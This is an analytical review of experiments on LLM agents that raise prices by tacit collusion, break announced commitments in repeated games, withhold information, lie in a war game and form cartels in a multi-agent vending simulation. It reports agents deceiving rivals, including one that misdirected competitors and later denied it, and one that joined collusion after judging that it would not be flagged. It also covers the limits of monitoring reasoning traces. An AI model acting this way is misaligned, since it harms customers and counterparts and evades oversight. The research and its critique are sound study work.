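| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1 sells | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
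|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 47 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 36 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.65 | 1.93 | 64 | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| 1.65 | 1.65 | 45 | 28.9 | 28.9 |

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives a competitive price of 1.47 from the condition for a firm's best price in a single round, p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), where s is the firm's share of all potential customers. At 1.47 each firm has a share of 0.47, which satisfies the condition, so neither firm gains by changing its price. Someone who owned both firms would instead set p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s), which gives about 1.93, because a customer who switches between the two products still buys from the same owner. At that price 27 of every 100 potential customers buy nothing, compared with 6 at the competitive price.

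Suppose both firms charge 1.93 and firm 1 considers cutting to 1.65. This is close to the best single-round reply, and it raises firm 1's profit by 7.6. If firm 2 never reacts, firm 1 collects that gain in every round. If firm 2 answers by charging 1.47 and firm 1 has to follow, firm 1 loses 11.5 a round compared with where it started, so a single round of retaliation costs more than the cut brought in. When the retaliation is permanent, the algebra of the repeated prisoner's dilemma applies again, and holding the price is at least as good if

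δ ≥ (41.3 − 33.7)/(41.3 − 22.2) ≈ 0.4,

where δ is the weight on next round's profit relative to this round's. A firm that cares about the future at all seriously should therefore leave its price alone if it expects retaliation, and cut if it doesn't. And when both firms expect retaliation, neither cuts, so the retaliation never shows up in the record. All an outsider sees is two flat lines.

### What the agents read and wrote

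In each round an agent received its unit cost, a maximum price that any customer would pay, and up to 100 rounds of history with its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices. It did not receive the demand formula. Its instructions gave no number of rounds, so it couldn't reason backwards from the end, and they did not say that the rival was a program. The agents could affect each other only through prices. (Agents that can email each other have formed cartels outright, as in the vending businesses described in a later section.)

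Each agent also kept two text files, one for plans and one for insights, which it rewrote every round and read in the next. In separate tests with a single seller, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it kept both files, in 11 when the experimenters erased the plans between rounds, and in only 6 when they erased both.

Fish and colleagues wrote two openings for the prompt. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore. One added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", which I find nearly redundant.

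The other prompt mentioned risky or aggressive pricing as a way to gather data, and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". We can call the first the profit prompt and the second the sales prompt. Each prompt had 21 runs, and both firms in a run received the same prompt.

Prices ended up above 1.47 under both prompts. Under the sales prompt they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, with a profit of 28.6 per firm. Under the profit prompt they were higher, sometimes above 1.93, and total profits came close to what a single owner could have earned. The sales prompt had not given its agents any new knowledge, since fresh agents under either prompt said 20 times out of 20 that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The wording changed how the agents acted on that fact. If an agent took the warning about undermining profitability as a hint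 against price cuts, for instance, ambiguous instructions would explain part of the effect.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, and reran the profit prompt at the high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 still overcharged customers, with an average price of 1.79 and a median of 1.72 over 21 runs. The average profit was 27.2, but two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would earn about 32 each, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, rounds or firms.

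### Putting a sentence into the plan

Agents under the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. The prompt could have influenced both the writing and the prices, so Fish and colleagues tested the link between them with a method they call implantation. The method restarts the simulation from an earlier round with the same price history but different notes, which would be impossible with a human manager.

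Researchers picked three sentences from plans that agents had written under the profit prompt. One began "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". For each sentence, they went back to each of rounds 2 to 13 in all 42 runs, replaced one agent's plan with the sentence, emptied its insights file and let it set a price. They did this for both agents, for a total of 3,024 reruns. The new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the original prices in the same rounds. When they repeated the test with four sentences about undercutting, in 4,032 reruns, prices were on average 0.038 lower than the originals.

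Fish and colleagues acknowledge that emptying the insights file could have moved prices by itself. But they emptied it in both experiments, starting from the same histories, and prices moved in opposite directions. The difference of 0.077 between the two must therefore come from the content of the sentences. This is good evidence that the text of a plan affects the next action, and better evidence than plausible-sounding traces.

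The effect is small, though. The whole difference of 0.077 is about a sixth of the gap between the competitive price and the joint-profit price. Each rerun also measured a single price in one of the first 13 rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether prices in round 250 still depended on anything in the plan. The 3,024 reruns all branch off from 42 runs, so they are less independent than 3,024 separate runs would be.

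The agents also rarely mentioned price wars in their plans. Of the 88,419 sentences they wrote, 239 included a mention, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The agents wrote 25,200 plans, so they expressed the worry about price wars that is supposed to have kept prices high in at most about one plan in a hundred.

Fish and colleagues infer that the profit prompt already disposed agents to avoid price wars, even when the agents didn't write about them, because the price-war sentences raised prices by only 0.020 in runs with that prompt, compared with 0.058 in runs with the sales prompt. The undercutting sentences had a larger effect under the profit prompt, lowering prices by 0.050, compared with 0.025 under the sales prompt. This interpretation may be right, but both differences would also appear if prices under the profit prompt were higher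 to begin with and so had less room to rise and more room to fall.

A more basic problem is that every implanted price-war sentence contains an instruction as well as a prediction. An agent that reads "avoid drastic price drops" in its own notes may just be following that instruction, whatever reason comes after it. A test for foresight would implant only the prediction, for example that the competitor matches every cut within a round, and in other reruns the opposite prediction, that the competitor never reacts. If prices rose after the first and fell after the second, the agent would be drawing the conclusion itself. Researchers have approached the same question in a board game by deleting predictions from a reasoning trace instead of adding them.

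### Whether anyone retaliates

Holding a price up out of fear of retaliation makes sense only if the rival would in fact retaliate. Fish and colleagues looked for this by fitting an equation to the prices from round 101 onwards:

price now = constant + γ · own last price + λ · rival's last price.

Agents tended to follow their rival's price up and down, more so under the profit prompt (λ = 0.103) than under the sales prompt (λ = 0.022). Their own prices were slow to change, with γ at 0.484 under the profit prompt and 0.280 under the sales prompt. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

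The worked example suggests that the punishments were mild. Suppose a rival responds at the profit-prompt rates to a cut from 1.93 to 1.65. In the next round it lowers its own price by 0.103 × 0.28, or about 0.03. If the cut lasts, the rival's price settles about 0.06 lower, at 1.87, and the firm that made the cut earns about 39 a round, up from 34. On these averages, a cut would have raised its profit. Perhaps the agents expected more retaliation than they would have met, or weren't weighing retaliation at all. The equation assumes that responses are proportional to the size of the cut, so it could miss a sharp reaction to a large one. Forcing one agent to make a large cut would show how strongly the other reacts.

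Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, but without the implantation test, which would have cost too much. The profit prompt again produced higher prices, with 76% of runs ending above the competitive price, compared with 29% under the sales prompt. But λ was now larger under the sales prompt (0.165) than under the profit prompt (0.077), so the link between steeper retaliation and higher prices did not replicate. The DeepSeek agents also changed their prices so slowly, with γ at 0.83 or above, that small responses accumulated. At these rates, a lasting cut of 0.28 would eventually lower the rival's price by about 0.27, and the firm that started it would earn about 30 a round, which is less than 34. By this measure, the DeepSeek agents punished cuts more effectively than GPT-4 but charged less. Garra warns that prices had mostly settled by round 101, so the estimates may largely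 reflect prices that were barely changing.

High prices require neither threats nor a seller that fails to maximise profit, though economists have usually assumed that they need one or the other. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. In their model, one seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best fixed price it could have chosen in hindsight. The other seller only has to earn at least as much as it would by pricing at random. It may draw its prices from a fixed distribution that ignores everything its rival does, in which case it cannot make threats. Prices still end up above the competitive level, and some pairs of threat-free strategies lead to near-monopoly prices even though neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm.

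Nobody has shown that language model agents are no-regret learners, so the theorem doesn't explain what GPT-4 did. Still, the theorem means that we can't infer a threat from a high price alone.

One run in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) looks like a case of this kind. It used Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and nobody pays more than 0.36. One agent used Fish and colleagues' design, while the other read a summary of past rounds and chose from a grid of prices. In the last 100 rounds, the first agent always charged 0.36, although its rival went one step lower in a third of them, taking the whole market each time. The rival earned 66% of the profit over those rounds. Since the first agent never responded to the cuts, a policy of punishing them doesn't explain why it kept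 its price at the maximum.

### How easily the high prices disappear

In most of these experiments, both firms used the same model, prompt and information, but real competitors would differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied these one at a time in the same market, using a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and ten runs per condition. A "patient" agent was instructed to use a discount factor of 0.95, and a "myopic" agent a factor of 0, so that only the current round's profit counted.

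| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| One patient agent and a trained Q-learning program | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 |
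| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 1.31 |

Differences in patience and information between agents lowered prices substantially, though not to the competitive level. A difference in model size had little effect. The larger model tended to hold a steady price, and the smaller one came to follow it.

The evidence that adding sellers brings prices close to the competitive level is weaker than it looks. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with a competitive price of 1.47 and report that five sellers, at 1.51, were only 3% above it. But the competitive price falls as sellers join the market, and the demand formula puts it at about 1.31 for five sellers. The 1.51 is about 15% above that, even though it is the lowest of the five sellers' prices in the final round, averaged over runs that never settled. Three sellers charged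 2.00, almost exactly what a single owner of all three firms would charge.

Prompts could affect prices more than any of these factors. In a smaller set of tests with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, Keppo and colleagues found that two patient agents charged 2.31. When the prompt also asked the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, they charged 1.04, barely above cost.

Both prices are poor choices for the firms. At 2.31, so many customers would stay away that each firm would earn about 24 on the scale of the worked example, hardly more than the 22 it would earn under competition. At 1.04, it would earn about 2. An agent that understood the market and wanted to compete fairly would have charged 1.47. GPT-5-mini seems to have switched from one stereotype of a market to another, which looks more like role play or recall than a calculation of how its rival would respond.

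A milder prompt, which warned that the market was under surveillance, had a smaller effect. When Garra added this warning to the profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58. Reducing the agents' profits when prices stayed high lowered it more, to 1.51. The agents saw only the reduced profits, and a search of their plans found no clear sign that they had recognised a penalty. These figures are rough, with seven runs per condition, but they show that the agents adapted to a change in payoffs that the prompt didn't mention. Of the four explanations set out earlier, pursuit of a goal best predicts this adaptation. However, the adaptation requires only that agents learn from their profits, which a Q-learning program also does.

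Bichler and colleagues found that the form of the information given to agents also mattered. Their agents reproduced the original design's high prices in the two-seller market. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the round-by-round history with a summary cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. Letting the agent state a probability for each price instead of naming a single price made little difference. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion", which has a legal meaning. They also do not claim that the high prices are an equilibrium, since they haven't tested whether an agent could have done better by deviating.

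### Whether the reasoning matches the prices

If agents explain their prices in writing, a regulator might hope to catch collusion by reading the explanations. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined this with nine models in two-firm markets and eight of those models in three-firm markets. They measured the accuracy of the written traces in two ways. First, they had another language model list the causes an agent mentioned, such as its rival's price affecting its own, and used statistical tests to check whether past values of the stated cause helped predict the effect. Second, they compared how cooperative or competitive a trace sounded with whether the agent then priced above or below its rival's last price.

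Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model. With two firms, it captured 98% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. The language in its traces was about as cooperative as its prices, but the traces scored poorly for how accurately they described the causes of those prices. GPT-5 scored best on this measure and still captured 56% of the extra profit. Across the nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between how collusive a model was and how accurately it described the causes of its prices.

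The accuracy of a trace is therefore a poor guide to whether agents are colluding. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring reasoning cannot serve as a safeguard by itself. This is fair, but it doesn't mean the cooperation was invisible in the traces. They note that a regulator could have identified the Claude models' coordination from the reasoning alone.

Sonnet's low score may also be due more to the test than to the model. In one three-firm run, its traces referred to every rival, but the statistical test detected only one of the six possible links between firms' prices. Tests of this kind can detect a link only when prices move. If each agent holds its price steady because it expects a cut to provoke its rivals, that expectation could be the whole cause of the price, yet the test would find no link. An experimenter would have to disturb the market to learn whether the traces give an unfaithful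 explanation of the pricing or the expected retaliation is in fact deterring price cuts.

Bichler and colleagues give another reason for caution about linking agents' notes to their prices. When agents saw the full history, including their rival's prices, 96 to 99% of their notes discussed the opponent, with themes such as avoiding price wars. When they saw only summaries without the rival's prices, 3 to 6% of notes discussed the opponent, and prices were lower. The difference in information may have changed the notes and the prices separately, a possibility that implantation was designed to exclude.

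For agents that updated their prices every 25 rounds from such summaries, Bichler and colleagues could approximate the pricing without using the notes. They wrote a short rule that mostly sticks to its recent prices, favours those that have lately been profitable, and seldom tries higher ones. The rule contains no model of the rival, yet in simulations it came within 0.02 of the agent's final price on average, closer than any alternative mechanism they tried. It does not reproduce the behaviour of the agents that kept prices high. Those agents may be doing something more strategic, but Bichler and colleagues have not identified what.

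### Where the plan came from

The implantation experiment shows that a sentence in a file partly determines the price an agent sets. It doesn't explain why the same model wrote such sentences a round earlier. The agent could have worked out from its sales that a price war would hurt, repeated common business advice, or taken a cue from the prompt. Fish and colleagues leave open what in a model's training produces the aversion to price wars, since nobody can yet reliably trace an output to particular training documents. They raise the possibility that papers and court cases about collusion, including their own paper, teach this aversion to later models.

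One of their tests bears on whether the agents weighed a quick gain against later retaliation. They changed the sales prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, which might have lowered prices if the agents were making that calculation. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before, and the plans mentioned price wars more often. Agents that considered both the future and the new instruction could still have kept prices high, because a preference for earlier profit need not make a price cut worthwhile. In the worked example, with permanent retaliation, a cut pays only if next round's profit counts for less than about 40% of this round's. When Keppo and colleagues set the weight on the future to zero, their DeepSeek agents did drop to the competitive price.

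In one run by Keppo and colleagues, the larger of two DeepSeek models wrote about potential price wars as early as round 3. It had seen only two rounds of prices and could not have learned from them that price wars are costly, so the warning must have come from its training or its prompt. A Q-learning program, by contrast, has to earn low profits before its table reflects them. The agent may still have reasoned about its prices, since a newly hired manager also arrives with secondhand beliefs about price wars and can reason from them. Keppo and colleagues take no position on whether their agents reasoned about price wars or retrieved familiar advice. The distinction would matter in a market where the advice is wrong, for example because the rival's price is fixed by contract. There, an agent that reasons about its rival should start undercutting, while one that repeats the advice would keep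 warning of a price war.

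## Promises made and broken in repeated games

The pricing agents could affect each other only through their prices. When agents can also talk, they can say one thing and do another, and researchers who record both can count the mismatches. If the agents write down their intentions before they speak, researchers may be able to tell whether they planned the mismatch.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, collected such records from groups of five agents that played the same game for ten rounds. The study used six games and three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. All five agents ran on the same model in 18 conditions, and the group mixed two models in the other 108. Each condition had 20 groups, for a total of about 126,000 agent-rounds (one agent's play in one round).

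### A plan, an announcement and an action

Every round has three stages. Each agent first writes a private plan stating what it intends to do, what it will say publicly and how it will react to the others. The agents then announce their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, each agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses the action that determines its points. Announcements are not binding and agents lose no points for making them, so they are what game theorists call cheap talk. After the round, each agent learns what the others did and gives each of them a trust score from 1 to 5. The agents read these scores before writing their next plans.

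An agent breaks its commitment if its action differs from its announcement. The premeditation rate is the share of these breaches in which the announcement also differed from the planned action:

premeditation rate = (agent-rounds where action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / (agent-rounds where action ≠ announcement).

One of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, shows how the scoring works. Five diners split a bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 points and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more points from her meal and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only 1.2 of that. She gains 3.8 whatever the others order, and the other four lose 4.8 between them. Each diner scores 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

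Here is an invented round:

| Agent | Plan | Announcement | Order | Points | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | 0.6 | Honest |
| B | Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | 5.6 | Premeditated breach |
| C | Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | 5.6 | Impulsive breach |
| D | Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | 0.6 | Planned a breach but kept its word |
| E | Cheap | Expensive | Cheap | 0.6 | Premeditated breach |

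B, C and E broke their commitments. The breaches by B and E count as premeditated, so the premeditation rate is two thirds. The measure treats B and E the same, even though B took advantage of anyone who believed it, while E did what was best for the group and earned 3.8 points less than if it had kept its word.

### How often agents broke their word

The table shows the results for groups that ran on a single model. Each cell gives the share of commitments that agents broke, followed by the premeditation rate in brackets.

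| Game | What each agent chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or expensive dish | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | Going out, which pays only if fewer than half go, or staying in | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | A catch of 0 to 5 fish, from a lake that collapses if the total exceeds 15 | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
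| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to volunteer, when everyone loses if nobody does | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | How many of 5 tokens to put into a shared pot | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | A costly effort of 0 to 5, when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Across these conditions, agents broke about half of their commitments. About four in five of the breaches counted as premeditated, including nearly all of those in the three conditions with the most breaches. But a model's record in one game is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Llama kept 90% of its announcements about fishing and almost none about going to the bar. Claude never broke its word in the Weakest Link, but broke it 62% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

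GPT-5.2's low premeditation rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma makes sense given the rules. A volunteer scores 0. The others score 1 each if somebody volunteers, but everyone scores −5 if nobody does. An agent's best action therefore depends on what the others will do, but it writes its plan before it hears from them. An agent that promises to volunteer and then hears two others promise the same has a sensible reason to drop out, which it could not have known when it wrote the plan.

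In the first round, every Llama agent in all 20 groups scored −5, which means nobody volunteered. Since 98% of them broke their announcements, nearly all must have promised to volunteer. Not volunteering is the best reply only for an agent that expects somebody else to volunteer, so if these agents were working out a best reply, they must have believed the others' promises while breaking their own.

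### Announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one

GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their commitments almost equally often in the Diner's Dilemma, but in opposite directions. GPT agents typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they averaged 2.00 points. Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99 points, close to the highest average a whole group can earn.

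"Deception" poorly describes what the Llama agents did. Milkowski and Weninger (2026) write in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* that deception can mean falsifying a claim, hiding information or speaking in a way that invites a wrong belief. The Llama agents' announcements were false, but after one round each agent had seen its partners announce the expensive dish and order the cheap one. It could then predict their next orders by reversing their announcements, which made the false announcements as informative as true ones.

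A Llama agent also seems to have nothing to gain from being believed. Some diners might order the cheap dish only if others promise to do the same. GPT's false announcement would exploit such a diner, while Llama's would discourage her from ordering the cheap dish. Llama agents gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 means that a player "will definitely defect/lie", even though their partners ordered the cheap dish almost every time.

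In an earlier experiment with one-shot games, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, did sort breaches by who benefits. The researchers assigned promises to nine models and then asked for a private action. The models broke 56.6% of the promises. They did so 73% of the time when a breach could help the agent without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when it could help the agent but hurt the group. A breach that hurts the agent and helps the group counts as altruistic, and this category is the closest match for the Llama agents' cheap orders.

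The 56.6% figure partly reflects which promises the researchers assigned. In the Public Goods game, an agent that maximizes its points contributes nothing, so it would break five of the six promises it could receive. For most models, the reasoning given for most broken promises showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. However, the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so the models may have left out the promise for brevity.

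Llama did much worse alongside other models. One Llama agent dining with four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points to their 2.37, and with four Claude agents it averaged 0.02 to their 2.62. Announcing after everyone else made its results slightly worse. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. This fits the single Llama agent's losses, but not the all-Llama groups, whose members ordered the cheap dish even after the other four had announced the expensive one. It also doesn't explain why, in a group with three GPT agents, two Llama agents finished 2.85 points ahead of them.

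### What changed over ten rounds

Some groups became much more honest over time. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every commitment in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. Their average score stayed at about 2.00, which is what diners get when they all order the expensive dish. The agents became more honest by no longer promising to order the cheap dish, while they continued to order the expensive one.

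In the Public Goods game, GPT and Claude agents both became more honest, but with different results for their groups. The game multiplies the tokens in the pot by 1.5 and shares them equally, so a group's average score is 5 plus half its average contribution. GPT's breach rate fell from 97% in the first round to 1% in the ninth, when its average score was 5.00, so its agents were honestly announcing that they would contribute nothing. Claude's breach rate fell from 100% to 8% by the last round, while its average score rose from 5.00 to 6.07 because its agents went from contributing nothing to contributing about two tokens each.

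Other groups showed no such trend. Llama broke between 83% and 91% of its Public Goods commitments in every round, and GPT's breach rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10% in the first round to 38% in the sixth. Shi and colleagues think the agents that improved may have been adapting to poor results, but warn that they could instead have been following simple rules that depend on the prompt. From the second round on, the prompt included the agent's own notes on who had kept their word, which could have drawn its attention to honesty whether or not honesty improved its results.

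### What a written plan can show

Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation because a private plan, like a reasoning trace, is generated text that may not reflect what causes the action.

The prompts may also have encouraged planned breaches. They had separate questions about what each agent would do and what it would say, which could imply that the answers should differ. This may be why Llama announced one dish after planning to order another. The harness then showed the agent its plan before the announcement and again before the action. An agent that acted as planned may have been following its notes, as the pricing agents did when researchers put new sentences into theirs. Similar edits to the plan, such as replacing "expensive" with "cheap", would show how much the agent's choice of dish depends on it.

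The formula can also count a change of mind as premeditation, because it compares the announcement with the planned action whether or not the agent planned to say something false. Suppose an agent in the El Farol game plans to go out. It hears two others say they will go, so it decides to stay in and says so. Two later speakers say they are staying in as well. The agent concludes that at least one of the first two will probably change their mind, so it goes after all. It never planned a false announcement, but the breach counts as premeditated because its announcement differed from both its plan and its action.

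In games with more than two actions, an agent might plan to catch three fish, announce five and catch one. Shi and colleagues say that such a breach is not premeditated, because the action didn't match the plan, but their formula would count it as premeditated.

### When agents can keep quiet

An agent that must make an announcement every round cannot hide its intentions by staying silent. To test whether the high premeditation rates came from the agents or from the games' setup, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gather resources, depend on a settlement that can run down, and write whatever they like to one another. The prompts gave the agents goals in narrative form and never mentioned deception or strategy. The goals were aligned, competitive or mixed, depending on the group. The experiment produced 6,000 agent-rounds.

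Agents still planned some of their deception in advance. Premeditated rounds outnumbered impulsive ones by 4.01 to 1 among agents with competing goals, while impulsive rounds outnumbered premeditated ones by 4.23 to 1 among agents with aligned goals. In 61% to 93% of premeditated rounds, agents sent no deceptive message because they carried out a plan to withhold information instead.

*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that covers the experiment at greater length, describes how to detect this. A log of what each agent has discovered serves as the ground truth, and a language model judges whether deception was premeditated. Suppose an agent finds a store of grain, decides to keep it for itself and writes to the others only about the weather. If everything it writes is true, checking the messages alone would find nothing wrong, but comparing them with the log and the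 agent's stated intentions would reveal the omission.

Whether such silence is deceptive depends on what the others are entitled to expect. A poker player hides her cards without deceiving anyone, because nobody expects her to show them. Likewise, a competitor who doesn't report a find deceives nobody unless the group has agreed to share information. Silence is more misleading between agents that are supposed to be feeding the same settlement.

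Surprisingly, agents with aligned goals sent the highest proportion of deceptive messages, 28.65%, compared with 21.65% for competitive agents and 19.31% for mixed groups. This is partly because competitive agents withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources. If, hypothetically, aligned agents sent 90 messages in 100 opportunities to report something and competitive agents sent 30, these percentages would give about 26 deceptive messages against 6 or 7. Shi and colleagues found that the difference between aligned and competitive groups was 2.22 standard deviations per opportunity, but only 0.65 per message.

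Sending fewer messages would lower the proportion that are deceptive if competitive agents stayed silent mainly when they had something to hide, and the many silent premeditated rounds suggest that they often did. Aligned agents kept sending messages, and their falsehoods were mostly unplanned. Agents also made up information two to seven times as often in late rounds as in early ones, as the settlement's resources ran low, and Shi's thesis concludes that deception is more closely related to scarcity than to the agents' goals.

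Some of these falsehoods may be mistakes. An agent that misremembers what it found will contradict the log just as a liar would, and it has more to misremember in a long game. Aligned agents have no obvious reason to mislead each other, so it would be worth ruling out error before treating 28.65% as a rate of deception.

The experiment shows that planned deception can take a form that the announcement games could not reveal. It doesn't show how much of the premeditation in those games came from their set-up, because the model, the task, the goals and the method of identifying premeditation also differed. Running the Diner's Dilemma with and without the planning stage would test this more directly.

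### When a changed mind counts as a lie

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, used a simpler criterion in a game about war and shared resources. Twenty agents running on GPT-5-mini build up industry and armies for up to 40 turns, and all of them lose if they exhaust a shared biosphere. The prompt falsely tells them they can restore it. In most versions, agents also tell their neighbours whom, if anyone, they will attack on the next turn. This declaration counts as a lie if the agent's next action doesn't match it.

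By this measure, 44% of declarations were lies when the prompt didn't give permission to lie, and 65% were lies when it did. Bhandary and colleagues divide the lies into three types. In a bluff, an agent threatens an attack and doesn't carry it out. In a diversion, it threatens one target and attacks another. In a backstab, it promises peace and attacks. Permission to lie raised diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations and increased bluffs by less.

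Backstabs made up only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations, which Bhandary and colleagues take as a sign that the agents avoid outright betrayal. However, this rate is a share of all declarations, not just those that promised peace. If agents promised peace in only 4% of declarations, a backstab rate of 2% would mean they broke half of those promises.

In this game, an agent that declared an attack and then changed its mind would be counted as lying, and agents had good reasons to change their minds. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more military blocks than the target. Between the declaration and the attack, the target may arm itself or the attacker may lose blocks in another fight, and agents see their neighbours' current holdings before they act. An agent that sincerely meant to attack one neighbour but then found it too strong would be scored as bluffing if it held back, or as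 creating a diversion if it attacked another.

A declaration would also count as false if the model simply did not act on it consistently. In the rock-paper-scissors test described earlier, GPT-5-mini often failed to follow rules it had identified correctly. A model that unreliable could make many false declarations without intending to mislead.

The increase from 44% to 65% is better evidence that some of the lies were deliberate, since the rules of the game did not change. But telling a model that it may lie could also make it think it is supposed to. Permission had a smaller effect in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where agents bid for contracts and a language model compared their claims with private profiles of their abilities. Depending on the model, single-round bids contained a falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions by default, which left little room for an increase,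 and in 90% to 98% with permission. A change of mind can't explain these falsehoods, because an agent's abilities don't change while it writes its bid.

Communication was still somewhat useful in the war game, even though agents made false declarations. With declarations, the biosphere ran out in 7% of runs rather than 40%, but the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%.

To distinguish lies from changes of mind, researchers could ask each agent for a private forecast of its next attack as well as a public declaration. If the forecasts were wrong about as often as the declarations, the 44% would mostly measure how poorly agents predict their own behaviour. If the forecasts were usually right, the agents would be announcing things they did not expect to do. Researchers could then tell some agents that nobody would read their declarations. An agent that makes false declarations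 to mislead its neighbours would have no reason to continue, but one that makes them out of habit would probably keep making them. The same question arises when vending agents agree on a price and then undercut it, though those agents sometimes write down their reasons.

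## Competing vending businesses that agree on prices and defect

Agents that run simulated vending machines can choose whether to email their rivals and what to say, whereas every agent in the announcement games had to pick a declaration from the researchers' list each round. Several vending agents have used email to propose a minimum price, sometimes then undercutting the partners who agreed to it.

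Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built the simulation. One version runs a single agent and the other runs several at once, and press reports often mix up the two versions' results.

### One machine, or several on the same street

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, one agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The agent can take notes and set reminders during a full run, which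 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. The instructions tell the agent that its primary goal is to maximise its profits and balance, and that it will be "judged solely" on that balance. For at least one round they also included the words "Do whatever it takes". So the agents did not have to come up with the goal of making money.

The multi-agent version is called the Arena. Each agent has its own machine at the same location and its own score, and the agents can email each other, trade goods and send money. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option. In a July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could report each other to management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report got the same automatic reply that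 the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened.

The same article presents $11,182, the average balance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as the result of a year of competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also includes that figure in its account of the broken agreements. But Opus 5 earned that money in the single-agent version, where it had no rivals. In the Arena, it finished second with about $7,000.

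### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

In February 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, organised a price cartel in the Arena. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how bottled water rose to $3 and the agent wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" The agent also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock. The remark shows that the agent took credit for the higher price afterwards, but a forecast written before the first email would be better evidence that it had expected the result.

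Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, reported fewer cartels and none of the deception seen in the preceding models. Before accepting one price agreement, Opus 4.8 wrote about whether anyone would report it and noted that coordination "isn't flagged as against rules here". It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Another time, it turned down a rival called George because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks the model declined out of fear of the consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given a different reason, writing that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion."

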